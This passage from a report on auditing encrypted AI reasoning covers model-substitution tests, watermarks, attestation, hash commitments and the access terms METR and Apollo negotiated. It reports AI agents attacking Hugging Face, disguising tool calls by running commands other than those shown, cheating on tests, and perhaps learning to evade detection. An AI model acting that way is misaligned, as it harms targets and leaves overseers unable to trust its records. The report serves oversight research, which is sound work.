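The `model` field in a response is the provider's own claim. For Claude, the encrypted block gives some further evidence because each model can read only certain other models' blocks. Suppose a reseller claims to use Opus 5.5 but sends requests to Sonnet 5.5. On Anthropic's API, Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5 but not from Sonnet 5.5. An evaluator with a direct Anthropic account could send the reseller's block to Fable 5.1 with the beta header. A `model_binding_mismatch` would indicate that the block didn't come from Opus 5.5. The reseller can't forge the block, but it may have added its own instructions to the prompt, in which case the block would fail the prefix check instead. The test assumes that Anthropic labels its own models correctly.

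Most research on model substitution compares an API's responses with those of a trusted reference:

- **Comparing two sets of responses.** Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe model equality testing, an earlier method by Gao and colleagues. It collects responses to the same prompts from the API and the reference, measures how different the two sets of strings are, and tests whether chance could explain the difference.
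- **Detecting occasional substitution.** The method of Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, needs a few hundred requests to detect a provider that swaps the model in 10% of cases. It met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest endpoints in the test. The requests cost cents, but the auditor also has to score the responses on a local GPU.
- **Separating substitution from changed settings.** *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time, but a small temperature change on the same model only 8% of the time.
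- **Testing a reseller.** *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's API with the official one, using questions near the limits of what a model knows. It can't test the official provider, because that provider is the reference.

DiFR itself uses a stricter test, in which the auditor and provider share a random seed, the number that sets the random choices during generation. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model and checks whether it would have picked the same tokens. Normally, more than 98% of them match. Within 300 output tokens, the method distinguished the correct model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers.

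An outside auditor can't use DiFR on Claude or GPT-6 because it requires the model's weights. The auditor would also need the hidden reasoning, since the model's answer depends on it.

When Anthropic or OpenAI serves its own closed model, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare it with, but they can still test whether the model has changed. An evaluator can save several hundred responses to fixed prompts during the original evaluation, then collect new responses to the same prompts before resuming a run and compare the two sets. If they clearly differ, the evaluator has good reason not to combine the old and new results. Finding no difference makes a large change less likely, but it doesn't establish which model produced either set.

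### Watermarked summaries and attested execution

Providers could give outsiders better evidence if they cooperated. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose marking reasoning summaries with a statistical watermark. Before deployment, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of vocabulary tokens and trains a small add-on that makes its summaries use those tokens more often. The auditor later counts the listed tokens in a summary and calculates a score:

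```text
Z = (C − μ) / σ
```

Here *C* is the count, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation for summaries of that length in the auditor's calibration data. The auditor compares the score with a threshold for the model the provider claims to use. To guess which model was used, the auditor calculates a score for every model on the list and picks the model with the highest score.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark verifies only the summary if a separate system writes it. Anthropic uses a different model to summarise Claude's reasoning, so a watermark in the summary could show that the summariser used the add-on for Opus 5.5, but not that Opus 5.5 did the reasoning.

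Attested execution would provide stronger evidence. The model would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware can sign a statement about the program it ran. The signed statement could link a specific set of weights, a prompt and an encrypted block without revealing the reasoning. An auditor could then check the model's identity and the token count without relying on the provider's word.

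The protected environment has to include the generation itself. Hoque and colleagues point out that if it only counts tokens, a provider could feed it padded reasoning and still get a valid receipt. They discuss such an environment as a possible defence but didn't build one, and customers would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

Attestation could prove that a known program wrote the summary from the real reasoning, but the summary might still omit important parts. It could also prove that block 3 was in the model's context at step 4, but an evaluator still wouldn't know whether the block changed what the model did.

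Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its private data, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, a 2,000-token response would take about 23 days for the preparatory step and another 18 days for the proof.

### What the evidence supports

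The table applies to closed models with encrypted reasoning. "Verified" means the evaluator can test the claim directly, "trusted" means the evidence is the provider's own reports, and "unknowable" means nobody outside the provider can settle the claim with current APIs.

| Claim | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The provider issued this block and nobody altered it | The API accepts the block and rejects an altered copy | Verified, as long as the API still accepts the block |
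| The harness sent it back | The saved request | Verified by the evaluator; readers have to trust the log |
| It reached the model at this step | Input token counts, reports of dropped blocks and cache reads | Trusted |
| The model can use carried reasoning in this setup | The guessing game | Verified for the test conversation |
| The hidden reasoning at a step affects later behaviour | Many continuations from different blocks with the same visible history | Verified as an average effect |
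| This block caused this particular action | None | Unknowable |
| The reasoning had a certain length | Reported token counts, with ciphertext length as a rough check | Trusted |
| The reasoning said a certain thing | None without access to the original text | Unknowable |
| The summary matches the reasoning | The provider's description of its summaries | Trusted |
| The named model produced the block | The `model` field and, for Claude, which other models can read the block | Trusted |

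## How auditors obtain the reasoning behind the encryption

An auditor needs the provider's help to read reasoning block 3. OpenAI has let outsiders read raw reasoning several times, under terms that limited what they could examine and publish. Most of them read reasoning from new tests or from OpenAI's own records, not from blocks that customers had logged.

### Raw reasoning through an API

For its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had API access to the model with its original chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also gave METR access to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and answered a questionnaire about risks.

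With this kind of access, an evaluator could run the date-parser task and read the model's reasoning to see whether it considers the comment at step 3. The log would contain the readable text from the start, so nobody would have to match it to a ciphertext later. But this would be a new run, so its reasoning wouldn't reveal the contents of block 3 in an existing log.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

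The evaluation also shows how much an estimate can depend on reading a model's transcripts closely. METR estimated that the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't report how often the reasoning, rather than the actions, revealed the cheating. The cheating in its examples, such as a submission with code that exposed hidden tests, would probably be visible in the actions alone.

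Auditors who can read the raw reasoning still have unanswered questions. For its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on the model's reasoning traces and on OpenAI's assertions about matters such as training pressures. Auditors can't confirm those assertions by reading the traces, or rule out that training has cleaned up the text.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, has had similar access. In a September 2025 paper, Apollo and OpenAI stress-tested training meant to prevent such behaviour and quoted passages of raw reasoning from OpenAI's o3.

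Ordinary customers have occasionally been able to request the full reasoning too. In *Extended thinking* (2026), draft documentation from January for its European cloud, AWS told customers to contact their account team for the full reasoning of Claude 4 models. The documentation gave no criteria, and those models are now old, but a customer with a good reason loses little by asking.

### Reading the provider's own records

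METR's August investigation came closer to recovering the reasoning in a logged block. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning, which let them study how the agents had reasoned during the incident.

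OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't resume its runs or test what would have changed its decisions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

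OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR included others as labeled paraphrases. Readers of the public report therefore often have to trust METR's wording, as customers have to trust a reasoning summary.

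For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. This search could miss agents that discussed the attack but did not take part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

To test whether this collection was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, but if it had left out transcripts, there would have been messages with no known author.

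This test can't detect missing reasoning, because deleting a sentence from an agent's thoughts leaves no unexplained message behind. As evidence that no reasoning was missing, the investigators had OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction themselves.

Even an honest provider can supply a misleading record. METR estimated that in over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately disguised tool calls by running a different command from the one shown. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

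### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

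OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. These are the main terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Limits |
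|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Four months, six people | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo needs an attestation or its own evidence to publish what staff tell it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
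| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not specified | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR can sample its own material from the chosen run, including the recorded attempts at tasks, and set its own priorities within the agreed scope, which is better than receiving a finished collection of transcripts. Apollo asks whether reasoning would reveal subversion, which would be hard to answer without reading the original text.

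The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The assessors don't get access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve or reject individual members of the research teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

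Some of the terms protect the assessors. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo Research redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI withheld the reasoning from a particular step, readers could at least learn that the assessors hadn't seen it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

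Anthropic's terms are less settled. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic funds the work and has a joint business group with Accenture, although several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access, according to comments in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One commenter, from a security company, expected a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with the material.

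Under all of these arrangements, auditors examine the laboratories' own models and records. METR's access at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't let a university with an encrypted log of the date-parser run read block 3.

### A linked account or a request to the provider

If the model's reasoning blocks work only in the original account, the evaluator can give the auditor an account linked to it. The auditor can then resume the date-parser run and check whether the model behaves as reported, but still sees the reasoning only as ciphertext.

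To read block 3, the auditor would have to ask the provider to decrypt it. The provider could also replay the run with one sentence of the reasoning changed, which a customer can't do. The public APIs don't offer either service, so the parties would have to negotiate access.

The auditor may also have secrets to protect, such as test questions that would lose their value if the provider trained on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. A similar system might protect both sides' secrets by decrypting the encrypted blocks inside a protected environment, running the auditor's grader on the text and releasing only the scores.

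These are the differences between the routes:

| Route | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning through an API | The reasoning in new runs | That the API returns all of it, and that customers get the same model |
| Linked account | How the model continues from the logged blocks | That the blocks reached the model; their content stays hidden |
| Decryption on request | Text that the provider says came from the block | That the text is complete and really came from that block |
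| Replay by the provider | The continuations, perhaps with edited reasoning | That the provider used the logged block and made the requested change |
| Embedded evaluation | Transcripts, checkpoints and staff, within the agreed scope | That the records are complete, unless the evaluator can search the original storage |

### Proving that the text matches the block

Suppose the provider agrees to decrypt block 3 and sends back two pages of text. The auditor can check the text's token count against the log. If the log lists 900 reasoning tokens for step 3 and the text contains 300, some of the reasoning is missing. The auditor can also compare the text with the visible history, as with a summary.

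The guessing game can provide another check. During the original evaluation, the evaluator plays a few games and recovers each secret word by returning the reasoning block. The auditor later includes those blocks among the ones it asks the provider to decrypt, and checks that each word appears in the decrypted text. This would catch a provider that invented the reasoning in every block, but not one that altered only the embarrassing blocks.

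A cryptographic commitment would be much stronger. When the model finishes its reasoning, the provider calculates a hash and returns it in a readable field next to the encrypted block:

```text
commitment = SHA-256(random value + reasoning text)
```

The plus sign means the provider joins the two pieces of data. The evaluator saves the commitment in the log. If an auditor later gets permission to read the reasoning, the provider discloses the text and the random value, and the auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the logged commitment. Changing a single word would produce a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is not feasible in practice.

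The random value protects short reasoning. Without it, anyone with the log could guess a sentence such as "I'll run the tests first", hash it and see whether the result matches. The hash also has to be outside the encrypted block, because a customer can't compare anything with a hash they can't read.

This would prove that the provider hadn't changed the text since sending the response, but not that the encrypted block contained the same text. A dishonest provider could commit to a cleaned-up version and encrypt the original.

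The provider could close that gap by encrypting each block with its own key. To disclose block 3, it would release only that block's key, and the auditor would decrypt the logged ciphertext directly. Green's tests suggested that each company used one key for all customers, which it couldn't release, so this would require a different design. The encryption method would also have to prevent anyone from creating a ciphertext that decrypts to different texts under different keys.

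An auditor who had the key and confirmed that the API still accepts the block would know what text the provider gives the model when someone resumes the run. The auditor would still have to rely on the provider's word or on attested execution to know whether the model wrote that text.

CoIn's hash tree is a related idea, although it commits the provider to embeddings rather than the text. Extending it to the text looks technically easy but would only help with future runs, because a hash calculated today can't show what an old block contained when the provider created it.

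A company's internal runs also pose a problem because no customer has a log containing the commitments. OpenAI would have had to deposit the hashes with someone outside the company while its agents were running. The METR investigators could then have checked the transcripts against those hashes instead of relying on an attestation.

### When the reasoning is authentic but unclear

An auditor with the authentic text may still not understand it. In the August investigation, METR was unsure what parts of some reasoning excerpts meant and marked those parts in its paraphrases. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable, meaning misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading it. If block 3 came from such a model and didn't mention the comment, the omission would be weaker evidence that the model had overlooked the comment.

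In June, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR worried that if future models seem better behaved, they may only have learned to avoid detection. It argues that outsiders can't settle this with an ordinary pre-release test, because they need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes studying whether training suppresses evidence of misalignment.

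### The dispute over access

Anthropic's concerns about distillation, misuse and privacy are reasonable grounds for keeping raw reasoning from the public. Sharing it with only a few evaluators reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. The Hugging Face transcripts probably amounted to billions of tokens, which a competitor would find valuable.

Having evaluators read the text on the provider's premises, where they can't copy it, largely addresses that concern. But the companies also worry about what evaluators remember. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, measures discussed in October included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

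METR considers it very reasonable for companies to check reports for sensitive technical details, but its October proposal asks for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The hardest disagreements concern publication, because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. For example, a passage of reasoning might reveal how a company trains its models and also show that the model planned to deceive its users.

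On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, although both companies had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic disputes that this is true of all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over full reports and only redacts confidential information.

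The companies' control can influence a report even if they never use a veto. The METR investigators stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledged that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor who depends on companies for future invitations has a reason to soften criticism that a court-appointed expert wouldn't have.

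### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring access to raw reasoning. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under Measure 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and, if available, the models' chains of thought. The measure exempts models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

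The companies choose the evaluators by criteria they publish, and the code leaves "adequate" largely undefined. The measure covers access to models, so an evaluator could use it to request raw reasoning in new tests, but it doesn't oblige a company to decrypt block 3 for anyone who has the log.

The European Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents aren't sufficient. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 doesn't mention reasoning or customers' logs, though "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include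 decrypted text. Only the Commission can use this power, so an ordinary auditor would have to persuade it to act.

The main US commitment is an agreement that AI companies signed at the White House in September, in which they promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the steps are voluntary and that outside evaluators negotiate from a weak position. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from January 2028 will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These audits check whether a company follows the rules and might not involve reading any reasoning.

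An evaluator who may need block 3 opened should therefore negotiate this with the provider before the run. The agreement should specify who can request decryption, how long the provider will keep the keys, whether the auditor can compare the decrypted text with a commitment, and how much of that text the auditor can publish. It should also let the auditor report any request the provider refuses.
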